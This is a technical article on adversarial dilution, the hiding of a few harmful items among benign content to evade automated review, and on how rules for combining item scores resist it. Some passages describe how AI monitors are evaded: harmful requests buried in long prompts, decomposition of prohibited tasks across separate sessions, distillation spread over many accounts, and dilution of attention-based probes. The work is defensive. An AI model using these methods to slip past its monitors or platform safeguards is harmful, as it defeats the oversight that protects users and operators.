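# Adversarial dilution: hiding harmful items among benign content, and how to detect it

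## What dilution is and how it gets past automated review

Adversarial dilution is a way to evade automated content review by mixing a few items that break a service's rules into a large amount of ordinary material. A review system that judges the material as a whole, or can check only part of it, then lets everything through. By 2004, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages because the filters of the time combined the evidence from every word, and enough harmless words could outweigh the few that suggested spam. Photo hosts, social networks, corporate security teams and companies that sell access to AI models now face the same problem with far larger bodies of content.

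Suppose a user uploads 1,000 images to a photo host, and 5 of them break the host's rules. Each image is an *item*, the smallest unit that the review system scores. The upload is a *set*, a group of items that the system evaluates together. The set's *harmful share* is 0.5%, and the 995 benign images are *padding*. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, gives each image a *score* between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images that look more like violations. The host picks a *threshold* and flags anything that scores above it. *Recall* is the fraction of harmful items or sets that the host flags. The *false-positive rate* is the fraction of benign items or sets that it flags.

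Recall and false-positive rates are hard to interpret without knowing whether they count items or sets, and a single headline result can mix the two. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that monitors an AI model's internal activity for signs that a user is using the model for hacking. It catches 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign traces. A chunk is one request, action or explanation, and a trace is a recorded session, so the recall is per item and the false-positive rate is per set. If a trace held 100 chunks and the errors were independent, a 5% false-positive rate per trace would correspond to about 0.05% per chunk.

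### Four levels

Within a single document, the items are sentences or passages. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, shuffled harmful and harmless sentences into long prompts and asked three small open language models to list the harmful ones. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew. Newer systems may be much harder to fool this way. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports tests on six review systems in which a harmful request was buried in 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of benign text. The attack succeeded at most 5% of the time against any of the six, though the paper warns that this null result "is weaker than it looks".

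At the next level up, the set is a batch of separate files or records, as in the photo upload. The same is true of a dataset that a customer submits to fine-tune an AI model, which means adjusting its behaviour with further training. A handful of the dataset's thousands of examples may be intended to do damage.

An account's history is also a growing set of items. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes attackers who spread one attack over dozens or hundreds of sessions with an AI system, while the safeguards judge each message without using earlier ones.

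At the widest level, the set is the traffic of many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studies distillation campaigns, in which an operator queries an AI model on a massive scale to train another model on its answers without permission. The operator spreads the queries over so many accounts that each account looks like an ordinary customer's.

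*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) represents a contaminated batch of queries as (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, where P_b is the distribution of benign queries, P_a is the distribution of the attacker's queries, and ρ is the attacker's fraction of the batch. The formula applies whether the batch comes from one user, a group of accounts or the whole service. Padding the batch with benign queries lowers ρ but doesn't change P_a.

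### The average barely moves

The simplest way to score an upload is to average the scores of its images. Say that each harmful image scores 0.95 and each benign one 0.02, which would make this an excellent classifier. With harmful share h, the mean is

mean = 0.02 + h × (0.95 − 0.02).

At h = 0.005 the mean comes to 0.02465. A clean upload averages 0.020 and the contaminated one about 0.025.

A threshold set in that gap would be unreliable because real clean uploads do not all average 0.020. A family's beach photographs, which show a lot of bare skin, might average 0.025, the same as the contaminated upload. The attacker can also shrink the gap by adding more benign images. With 9,995 of them around the same 5 harmful ones, the mean drops to about 0.0205.

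The classifier labeled all five images correctly. The information is lost afterwards in the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the item scores into one score for the set. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) make the same criticism of detectors that reduce an account's history to a single harm score. They argue that slow attacks consist mostly of benign traffic, so averaging dilutes the signal the detector needs.

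### Large sets produce their own false alarms

The obvious fix is to flag the upload whenever any single image crosses the threshold, instead of averaging the scores. Benign images then can't offset a harmful image's score, but this rule has another problem.

If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign images, a clean upload of 1,000 contains 10 false flags on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. An alarm triggered by a single flag would therefore go off for almost every clean upload of this size. Counting the flags doesn't reliably identify the contaminated upload either. That upload would produce about 15 flags if the classifier caught all five harmful images, but roughly one clean upload in twelve has at least 15 by chance.

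To hold false alarms to 1% of clean uploads, the host needs a per-image rate p for which 1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.01. The answer is p ≈ 0.00001: 0.001%, or one image in 100,000, a thousand times stricter than before. (The calculation treats errors as independent. In practice they cluster, because one user's photographs resemble each other, and clustered errors spoil fewer sets, so the true requirement is somewhat milder.)

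The host can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but this also lowers recall by an amount that depends on the classifier. Suppose benign and harmful scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, on some suitable scale, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful images at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.001% rate, it catches about 26%. With five harmful images and independent misses, the host would still flag at least one of them 77% of the time. With one harmful image, the chance is only 26%, so the rule is weakest against an attacker who needs only one item to get through.

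Sometimes no adequate threshold exists. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that scores take a limited number of values. If some benign cases receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag them too, so the false-positive rate cannot fall below the fraction of benign cases with that score. A classifier that gives its top score to one benign image in 1,000 therefore cannot meet the host's requirement.

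In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson reached a similar figure from a different starting point. Axelsson calculated what fraction of alarms would be real on a small computer network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector never missed an intrusion, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per record would make a third of the alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still be paying attention to them.

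Real alert queues already contain a few attacks among many benign alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were real attacks, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Security teams respond by writing exclusions, which stop a rule from firing on such activity. Presumably, the exclusions also stop it from firing on any attack that resembles that activity closely enough.

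Content platforms face the same pressure from users whose posts they wrongly remove. Meta said in January 2025 that it would rely less on automated scanning. According to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, the company removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of that year, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful content, so an unknown part of the drop is due to posts that no longer counted as violations.

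Apple (2021) made a different trade-off in its plan, since abandoned, to detect known child sexual abuse images in iCloud photo libraries. The system would have compared each photo with a database of known images. In a test on 100 million innocent photographs, it produced 3 false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and planned to require about 30 matches before its servers could examine any of them. This was meant to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. The threshold also meant that Apple could not have seen the matches in an account with only 5, like the upload in the example. The error rate was low partly because the system only had to recognise copies of images already in the database and could not judge new ones.

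### Random samples miss rare items

A host that distrusts its classifier can have people review a random sample. If a fraction h of a large collection is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones is (1 − h)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful item, n must be about 3/h, or about 3,000 items if 0.1% of the collection is harmful.

The 1,000-image upload is slightly easier to check because its harmful share is higher and the reviewer never draws the same image twice. The reviewer must still check 450 images, nearly half the upload, for a 95% chance of finding a violation. A spot check of 50 images finds one about 23% of the time. Doubling the size of a large collection by adding benign images doubles the number of draws needed for the same chance of finding a violation.

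The same arithmetic limits what a test can show about a detector's false-alarm rate. Khilar tested a detector on 960 windows of benign traffic and saw no false alarms, but concluded only that the rate is below about 12%. The windows came from only 24 different weeks, and windows from the same week are not independent, so Khilar counted them as 24 observations. Treating all 960 as independent would have suggested a rate below 0.3%.

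### Items that are harmful only in combination

All of this assumes that a reviewer who came across one of the five images would recognise it as a violation, which isn't true for some of the activity that researchers study as dilution.

A distillation campaign may consist of ordinary mathematics questions. No single question breaks a rule, so a reviewer who sampled 3,000 of them would find nothing to report. If the campaign is detectable, it is because many accounts ask similar things in the same week. Liu and colleagues describe this signal as a weak shift in the whole distribution of queries, and their detector flags batches without identifying the queries responsible.

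The two cases need different remedies. When each item is a violation on its own, a better item classifier helps, and a perfect one would solve the problem. When the items are suspicious only together, no item classifier can help, so the defender has to measure how the items relate to one another. This adds a new source of false alarms, because ordinary people also act alike. Khilar gives the example of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and found that a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looks just like a distiller. A success rate measured in one case is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when both papers use the word "dilution".

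### Decomposition, disguise and other names

*Decomposition*, which often accompanies dilution, means splitting a harmful task into steps that are each harmless alone. Removing the padding shows the difference between the two. A diluted upload is reduced to five images that any competent classifier would flag, while the requests in a decomposed attack still look innocent because the harm exists only once the attacker combines the answers.

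Decomposition can succeed without padding. Isak and Dressman gave nine AI models two prohibited tasks, already divided into innocent-looking steps, and varied only how the steps were delivered. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the steps arrived in one prompt, 26% when they arrived one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Two of the models, however, were hardly more vulnerable to separate sessions than to a single prompt. An attacker can also scatter the steps among unrelated sessions, so that the defender has to deal with both decomposition and dilution.

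Disguise changes the harmful item itself, whereas dilution changes what surrounds it. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) collects 5,002 real posts that online platforms' moderation missed until users reported them. Their writers had replaced words with others that sound alike, broken characters into parts or inserted symbols. In the example, disguise lowers an image's score from 0.95, while dilution leaves the score unchanged. A classifier trained on disguised posts may therefore do very well against disguise but be no better against dilution.

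"Adversarial dilution" is not a standard term in the literature. Isak and Dressman use it to mean almost the opposite of what it means here: an attacker floods an account's history with copies of malicious messages until they crowd out the other evidence. *Adversarial Word Dilution as Text Data Augmentation in Low-Resource Regime* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "adversarial word dilution" for a method of generating extra training data. In *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022), "content dilution" means misleading a classifier that reads both text and images by adding text to a post that contains both.

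Researchers use other names for the practice itself. Khilar uses the terms padding and mimicry. *NLLog* (2026), a paper on computer logs, combines them as "mimicry padding", meaning benign lines inserted into a suspicious session. Liu and colleagues use "mixed-traffic dilution" and "benign cover queries". The second term resembles "cover traffic", which hides real messages in anonymity networks. Researchers who study fake reviews and followers call it camouflage when fraudulent accounts also rate or follow the things ordinary people do.

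## Ways to turn many item scores into one score for the set

Machine-learning researchers study a version of the photo host's problem called *multiple-instance learning*. They call the set a bag and each item an instance, and only the bag has a label. For example, a pathologist may mark a tissue slide as cancerous without marking the cells that justify the diagnosis. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write the bag's label as Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ), where each y is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one. A host that tolerates no violations applies the same definition, since one bad image makes the upload bad.

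Aggregation rules differ mainly in how they handle wrong item scores. If the host knew the items' true labels, it could use their maximum as the set's score, but it has only estimates, some of them wrong.

The examples below use the same upload, in which violations score 0.95 and ordinary benign images score 0.02. To keep the arithmetic simple, false positives also score 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1% per image, a clean upload contains about 10 false positives, while at 0.01%, about one clean upload in ten contains any.

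### Averages and counts

The mean, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, barely separates the two uploads, which score 0.025 and 0.020. Ilse and colleagues call it "definitely a bad" way to combine item scores. They view averaging more favorably when it is applied to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to describe an item's content, because a second classifier can still work on the averaged embedding.

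A mean suits problems where the harm is widespread. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) introduces a rule called noisy-and, which gives a set a high score once the mean item score passes a learned threshold. The rule is meant to recognise drugs that change most of the cells in an image. It is a poor defence against dilution because an attacker who can add benign items can lower the mean.

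Weighting the average helps against some padding. *NLLog* gives more weight to log lines that contain rare words, so thousands of routine status messages count for less than in a plain mean. Varied benign lines with unusual words would presumably get high weights too, so an attacker could still dilute the average by padding with those.

The host can instead count the images that score above a threshold t:

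count = number of items with sᵢ > t.

Benign images can't lower a count of flagged images, but at a 1% false-positive rate the false flags hide the real ones, as in the earlier example. At a 0.01% rate, an alarm that requires two flags would go off for only about 0.5% of clean uploads, and it would catch the contaminated upload if the classifier flagged at least two of the five violations. But a count ignores how high the scores are, so an image barely over the threshold adds as much as one with a score near the maximum.

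### The maximum

Scoring an upload by its highest item score is equivalent to the single-flag alarm described earlier. Padding can't lower the upload's score, but one false positive is enough to raise it to 0.95. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01% per image, that happens in 9.5% of clean uploads.

The maximum is also awkward for training a classifier from set labels alone. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a paper on sound recognition, notes that only the highest-scoring moment in a recording gets an error signal, so the model learns nothing from the others. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that this can make training unstable. A host that already has a classifier trained on labelled images doesn't have this problem.

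Malware researchers have worked on resistance to padding more than most, because attackers have long appended harmless content to malicious files. They want detectors to be *monotone*, meaning that adding something to the input can raise the score but never lower it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) makes a detector monotone by forbidding negative weights, so no feature can count as evidence that a file is benign. In its test of appended content, 0.6% of malicious files evaded the modified detector. *More Is Never Less* (2026) treats a program as a set of text strings, takes maxima over them and passes the results to a monotone classifier.

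This protection can lower the detection rate. *More Is Never Less* cites an earlier monotone malware detector whose rate fell by about 13%, presumably because it could not use evidence of innocence, which is often valid. The guarantee also covers only added content, so it does not hold when new content replaces old. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies evaded the non-negative detector by appending content. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* had already found one way this can happen. The detector treated end-of-file markers as slightly suspicious, and the appended bytes replaced them.

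Taking the maximum also doesn't guarantee protection against padding inside an item. If a review system scores whole paragraphs, an attacker can add harmless words to a harmful paragraph and lower its score before the system takes the maximum. *More Is Never Less* reduces this risk by making each item a single string.

### Averaging the top k

Top-k scoring is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It averages only the k highest scores:

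top-k = (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎)/k,

where s₍₁₎ is the highest score, s₍₂₎ the next, and so on. Setting k to 1 gives the maximum and setting it to n gives the mean. *Multi-Instance Multi-Scale CNN for Medical Image Classification* (2019) uses a weighted version, on the reasoning that higher-ranked values should count for more.

With k = 5 and a 1% false-positive rate, the clean upload has about 10 images at 0.95 and the contaminated one about 15. The five highest scores are all 0.95 in both, so the rule gives both uploads the same score. If a better item classifier lowers the false-positive rate to 0.01%, the same rule gives nine in ten clean uploads a score of 0.02, because they have no false positives, while the contaminated upload still scores 0.95. An alarm set at 0.5 would then go off for a clean upload only if it contained at least three false positives, which happens about once in 6,500 uploads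 if errors are independent.

The choice of k matters as well:

| k | Clean, no false positives | Clean, one false positive | Five violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.206 | 0.950 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.253 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.025 |

A few benign outliers determine the result if k is too small, and benign scores dilute the harmful ones again if it is too large. At k = 100, the contaminated upload scores 0.067, and a family with many beach photographs could easily have a hundred images with an average that high.

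The best k here is 5 because there are 5 violations, but the host doesn't know that number. An upload with one violation has a top-5 average of 0.206, the same as a clean upload with one false positive. *Balancing Bias and Variance for Active Weakly Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that the number of positive items can vary greatly between sets, so one k may not suit them all. In content review, the attacker chooses how many violations to include. A statistical method called Higher Criticism avoids committing to one k by examining many cutoffs at once.

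Similar items cause a further difficulty. The top k segments of a video may all come from the same stretch of footage (*Bayesian Nonparametric Submodular Video Partition for Robust Anomaly Detection*, 2022). Similarly, a photo host's user might take 20 nearly identical pictures at a swimming pool. If the classifier misjudges one of them, it will probably misjudge the rest, and those pictures will fill all five places. The estimate of one in 6,500 would then be far too optimistic. The host could group near-duplicates and let each group fill only one place.

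### Set size

A value of k that works for 1,000 images fails for much larger sets. At a 0.01% false-positive rate, a clean library of 100,000 photographs contains about 10 false positives, so its top-5 average is almost always 0.95.

Using a fixed percentage instead of a fixed k causes the opposite failure. The top 0.5% of 1,000 images is 5 images. If the attacker adds 9,000 benign images, the top 0.5% becomes 50 images, and their average score falls from 0.95 to about 0.11 (assuming no false positives). Benign images can therefore dilute this average as they dilute the mean, although only the highest scores count toward it. A fixed percentage also makes little sense for small uploads, where 0.5% of 100 images is half an image.

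The threshold also has to change with the size of the set. Suppose a host counts flags from a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate per image, and wants to raise an alarm on at most 1% of clean uploads. If errors are independent, it needs to set the threshold at 5 flags for 100 images (5%), 19 for 1,000 (1.9%) and about 125 for 10,000 (1.25%). Neither a constant number nor a constant percentage would work, so the host should calibrate against clean uploads of roughly the same size.

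Padding can't lower the maximum score, but it still helps the attacker by moving the upload into a size class with a higher threshold. If the host uses the bell-curve classifier from the earlier calculation and flags 1% of clean uploads at every size, its chance of catching at least one of five violations is 95% among 100 images, 77% among 1,000 and 49% among 10,000. Using the 1,000-image threshold for 10,000-image uploads would keep the chance at 77%, but it would wrongly flag about 10% of clean uploads of that size.

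Padding can still help the attacker when the set's score is the maximum, but under these assumptions it takes a hundred times as many images to halve the detection rate. With the mean, the same increase reduces the signal to a hundredth of its original size.

### Noisy-or

Noisy-or treats each score as the probability pᵢ that the item is harmful, and computes the probability that at least one is:

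P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The probability that at least one image is harmful barely distinguishes a large clean upload from the contaminated one, even though it seems to be exactly what the host wants to know. A clean upload of 1,000 images scored at 0.02 each gets 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.999999998, and the contaminated upload also gets almost exactly 1.

The noisy-or formula is correct, but its inputs aren't really probabilities. If each image had a 2% chance of being a violation, an upload of 1,000 images would contain 20 violations on average. For 1,000 benign images to give a combined probability of 1%, each would need a score of about 0.00001, and few classifiers produce reliable probabilities that small. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) give an example from speech recognition in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*. Their model assigned a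 speech sound a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 frames (short slices of audio). Noisy-or combined these into 0.93, so the model appeared to have detected the sound although it hadn't located it anywhere. They conclude that noisy-or is suitable only for small sets, and in their experiments the maximum located sounds where noisy-or failed.

Noisy-or also assumes that the items are independent. Seven near-identical photographs scored at 0.5 each give a combined probability of 0.99, although the classifier has in effect made one uncertain judgement seven times.

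Li and Su (2026) choose noisy-or for *GCE-MIL*, a method for analysing tissue slides, because many weak responses can produce the same mean as one strong response. But noisy-or has the same problem, as the 130 frames show. Li and Su limit it by training a selector to admit only about 5% of a slide's patches. Whether that is enough depends on how low the remaining scores are, since fifty benign images at 0.02 each still combine to 0.64.

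*Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) points out that the product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to represent. Adding the values of −ln(1 − pᵢ) instead of multiplying avoids this. The clean upload then totals 20.2 and the contaminated one 35.1, whereas their noisy-or scores differed only in the ninth decimal place. But the total grows with every image, and a clean upload of about 1,740 images also reaches 35.1, so the threshold must again depend on set size.

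### Log-sum-exp

Log-sum-exp works as a dial between the mean and the maximum. *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) gives it as

LSE = (1/r) ln[(exp(r s₁) + … + exp(r sₙ))/n],

where a small r gives a result close to the mean and a large r a result close to the maximum. The exponential makes high scores count for much more than low ones, and r determines how much more.

The contaminated upload scores 0.028 at r = 1, 0.42 at r = 10 and 0.90 at r = 100. A clean upload with one false positive scores 0.022, 0.27 and 0.88. At r = 100 the rule is so close to the maximum that one false positive scores almost as high as five violations. Setting r = 10 separates the two uploads better but is more vulnerable to padding. Adding 9,000 benign images lowers the contaminated upload's score from 0.42 to 0.21 at r = 10, but only from 0.90 to 0.87 at r = 100.

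Padding can lower the result to at most ln(n)/r below the maximum. The result falls much more slowly than the mean does, but choosing r involves the same guess as choosing k.

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* describes a simpler related method called linear softmax, a weighted average in which each score is its own weight. It gives the contaminated upload a score of 0.20, which falls to about 0.04 with the extra 9,000 images.

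### Learned attention weights

Instead of choosing a dial setting by hand, a developer can let a model learn which items deserve attention. Ilse and colleagues compute an embedding hᵢ for each item and combine the embeddings in a weighted average:

z = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, with aᵢ = exp(eᵢ)/(exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)) and eᵢ = w·tanh(V hᵢ).

The number eᵢ is the item's relevance, and the model learns w and V during training. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. A final classifier then turns z into the probability that the set is positive. In one test, the sets contained images of handwritten digits, and a set was positive if it included a 9. The model received labels only for the sets, not for individual images, but in an example with 13 images it gave the high weights to the nines.

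The division becomes a problem as padding is added. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if all relevance values in a set of n items lie within a range of fixed width δ, no item's weight can exceed exp(δ)/n. Every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as the set grows. The proof also covers attention pooling, because the exponential-and-divide step above is a softmax. The range is fixed in the formula from Ilse and colleagues, because tanh lies between −1 and 1 and w does not change after training.

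Suppose each of the five violations has a relevance 5.7 higher than each benign image. Together they receive 60% of the weight in an upload of 1,000 images, 13% in one of 10,000 and 1.5% in one of 100,000. Veličković and colleagues measured an average range of about 5.7 in the attention of Gemma 2B, a small language model, but an image classifier could have a wider range. For each 2.3 added to the relevance gap, the set can be ten times larger with the same dilution.

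*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to monitor its Gemini models. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a request. The team's attention probes, which used a weighted average, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. The team instead took the maximum score over the input for each of several learned detectors, then added these maximums together. They say this also prevents dilution when only a small part of a long input is harmful.

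They also tested a rule that uses attention weights to average the scores within each window of 10 neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest average. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated false positives, but also of scattered violations. With a plain average over 10 neighbouring images, an isolated false positive gives a score of only 0.11, while five violations in a row give 0.49. If an attacker scatters those violations through the upload, each window also scores only 0.11.

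A more serious fault is that attention models can learn to treat harmless items as evidence that the whole set is harmless. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested for this with artificial data. During training, every negative set contained a distinctive harmless item that never appeared in positive sets. At test time they moved that item into the positive sets. A correct model should have ignored it, since the positive items were still there. Four widely used neural designs, including the attention-pooling layer from Ilse and colleagues, ranked the training sets perfectly but ranked every positive test set below every negative one. A network that took the maximum of its item scores ranked the test sets perfectly.

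Such an item would be ideal padding for an attacker. A few copies might do more than thousands of ordinary images, because they would lower the score directly, while ordinary images only dilute the weights. The artificial item was unusually easy to learn, so the result proves that the fault is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

Attention weights are also unreliable as a guide for human reviewers. When Li and Su removed the patches with the highest attention from tissue slides, the model's macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, fell by only 0.033 on average. This is partly because many slides contain several regions that support the same diagnosis, which is less likely in an upload with five violations. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, tested three-dimensional body scans and found that a baseline that ignored the images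 and always pointed to the middle of the scan located injuries and disease better than existing attention methods. Their remedy pushes the weights towards a bell-shaped curve over neighbouring slices, which makes sense for a tumour but not for violations scattered through an upload. *ASMIL* (2026) reports that the weights also keep shifting during training and concentrate too heavily on a few items.

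Learning from set labels is especially hard when the harmful share is low. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cervical smear may contain 10 to 20 malignant cells among 100,000 to 300,000 normal ones, and that methods trained on slide labels become much worse at finding the abnormal cells when these make up 1% or less of a positive slide. Models that learned only what normal cells look like and scored each new cell by its distance from normal did better. A content host is usually better placed than a pathologist because its reviewers can label individual images. It can train the item classifier on those labels and combine the scores with a simple rule such as top-k.

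### Matching known files

The host can avoid most of these difficulties when it is looking for known violations. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each file and looks it up in a list of hashes of those violations. An exact hash finds identical copies, and a perceptual hash also finds copies with small changes such as resizing. The host can then flag an upload if any file matches, or if the number of matches reaches a set minimum.

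Each lookup compares one file with the list, so the other 995 images don't affect it. Padding could still create accidental matches, as it does with a classifier, but these are extremely rare. At the rate in Apple's test, 3 in 100 million, a clean upload of 1,000 images has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of containing even one. The host can therefore act on a single match in sets where a single classifier flag would be very weak evidence.

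The list is limited to material that reviewers or investigators have already found. A new photograph or a newly generated AI image has no entry, even if the violation would be obvious to a person. A host that wants to find new material still needs a classifier and a rule for combining its scores.

### Harmful items that score low

If the attacker disguises the five violations so well that each scores 0.02, the upload produces 1,000 scores of 0.02, the same list as a clean upload. Any rule that uses only the scores must then give both uploads the same result. The disguised posts in *EvoHarmBench* are real examples of such evasion.

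If the classifier misses only three of the five violations, the top-5 average still falls from 0.95 to 0.39, below the alarm threshold of 0.5. A top-2 average would stay at 0.95, but the host would have had to choose k = 2 in advance and accept more false alarms. No choice of k would help if the classifier missed all five.

Attention pooling computes each item's weight from its embedding, so it can sometimes use differences that are lost in a single score. If the disguised images also have the same embeddings as ordinary photographs, they will get the same attention weights.

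## How small a share of harmful items statistics can detect

Every aggregation rule described so far fails at some harmful share or some set size. Statisticians have studied how rare and how faint unusual items can be before no rule can distinguish a set containing them from a clean one. Yuri Ingster answered this question in 1997 for a simplified model. His answer shows how much a better rule could improve detection and how much an attacker gains by adding benign items.

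### The sparse-mixture model

Suppose a set has n items with independent scores. Benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by τ. For the bell-curve classifier in the earlier examples, which caught 90% of harmful images at a 1% false-positive rate, τ is about 3.6.

Ingster tied both the harmful share h and the shift to the size of the set:

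h = n^(−β) and τ = √(2r log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The exponent β measures rarity. The set contains about n^(1−β) harmful items, which is √n items at β = 1/2 and a single item at β = 1. The number r measures strength. The highest of n benign scores grows roughly as √(2 log n), so at r = 1 a typical harmful item scores about as high as the highest benign one.

Padding the set with benign items raises β and lowers r, even though the harmful items stay the same. For example, ten harmful items with a shift of 4 have β = 0.75 and r = 0.87 in a set of 10,000, but β = 0.83 and r = 0.58 in a set of 1,000,000.

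### What padding does to the mean and the maximum

The sum of n benign scores has a standard deviation of √n, and the harmful items add n^(1−β)τ to it. Measured in standard deviations, the mean therefore moves by

n^(1−β)τ/√n = n^(1/2−β) √(2r log n).

If β exceeds 1/2, this goes to zero as n grows, because the power of n shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. Testing the mean fails to detect the harmful items once they number fewer than roughly √n, and an attacker can always reach that point by adding benign items.

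The maximum depends on the luckiest harmful item. Among n^(1−β) harmful scores, the highest is near τ + √(2(1−β) log n), and it has to beat the highest benign score, near √(2 log n). The maximum therefore works when

r > (1 − √(1−β))².

If the host accepts false alarms on 5% of clean sets, the alarm threshold for the mean test is 1.645 standard deviations. In a set of 10,000, the ten harmful items with a shift of 4 move the mean by 40/100 = 0.4 standard deviations, so the test flags the set 11% of the time, compared with 5% for a clean set. The maximum test needs a threshold of 4.41, which all 10,000 benign scores stay below 95% of the time. Each harmful item has a 34% chance of exceeding that threshold, so the chance that all ten fall below it is only 1.6%.

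With 1,000,000 items, the mean moves by 0.04 standard deviations. The maximum's threshold rises to 5.32, each harmful item exceeds it 9.3% of the time, and all ten fall short 38% of the time. The table gives the chance that each test flags the contaminated set, including the few cases where a benign item sets off the alarm:

| Items in the set | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |
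| 1,000 | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 98.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 100,000,000 | 5% | 20% |

As in the photo example, padding weakens the maximum slowly. Going from 10,000 items to 1,000,000 raises the threshold by only 0.91, so harmful items with a shift of 4.9 in the larger set would be as easy to catch as items with a shift of 4 in the smaller one. For the mean to reach a 98.5% detection rate, the shift would have to be 38 in the smaller set and 381 in the larger.

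### The detection boundary

Some other test might do better than both. Ingster found the limit for all of them:

- for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4, detection requires r > β − 1/2;
- for 3/4 < β < 1, it requires r > (1 − √(1−β))².

Above this boundary, the best test's false alarm and miss rates both approach zero as n grows. Below it, no test does better than guessing, even when β and r are known.

The two regimes come from choosing the cutoff that makes the harmful items most visible. Suppose the host counts the scores above √(2q log n). A clean set has about n^(1−q) of them, with random variation of about n^((1−q)/2), and the harmful items add about n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²). The harmful items' contribution is largest relative to this variation at q = 4r, where the cutoff is twice the shift, and it exceeds the variation if r > β − 1/2. But when r is above 1/4, twice the shift lies beyond the highest benign score.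 The host then does best by looking at the very top of the set, which gives the detection condition for the maximum score.

So, to this level of precision, the maximum is as good as any test when β is at least 3/4. When the harmful items are more numerous and fainter, the maximum needs a larger shift than the best test does. In a set of 1,000,000 with β = 0.6, or about 250 harmful items, the detection boundary is at a shift of 1.7, but the maximum needs 1.9.

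For ten harmful items, the boundary is a shift of 2.1 among 10,000 items and 3.1 among 1,000,000. An attacker whose harmful items have a shift of 4 would need about 160 million items to push them below the boundary. The boundary describes very large sets, though, so harmful items above it may still go undetected in a set of ordinary size. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes the zone between hopeless and easy detection as fairly narrow when the number of items is reasonably large, but the zone is wide with only ten harmful items. Among 10,000 items, a test based on the maximum detects about 16% of contaminated sets at the boundary, and the shift must be nearly twice as large before the test detects 98.5%.

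### Higher Criticism

The best cutoff depends on β and r, which a host doesn't know, so Higher Criticism tries many cutoffs. The statistician John Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results departs from the number expected by chance. In his example, a young scientist is delighted that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce an average of 12.5. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), David Donoho and Jiashun Jin extended Tukey's measure from one significance level to a range of levels.

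The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each item's score to a p-value, the probability that a benign item would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎, …, p₍ₙ₎.
3. For each i up to about n/2, compute HCᵢ = √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
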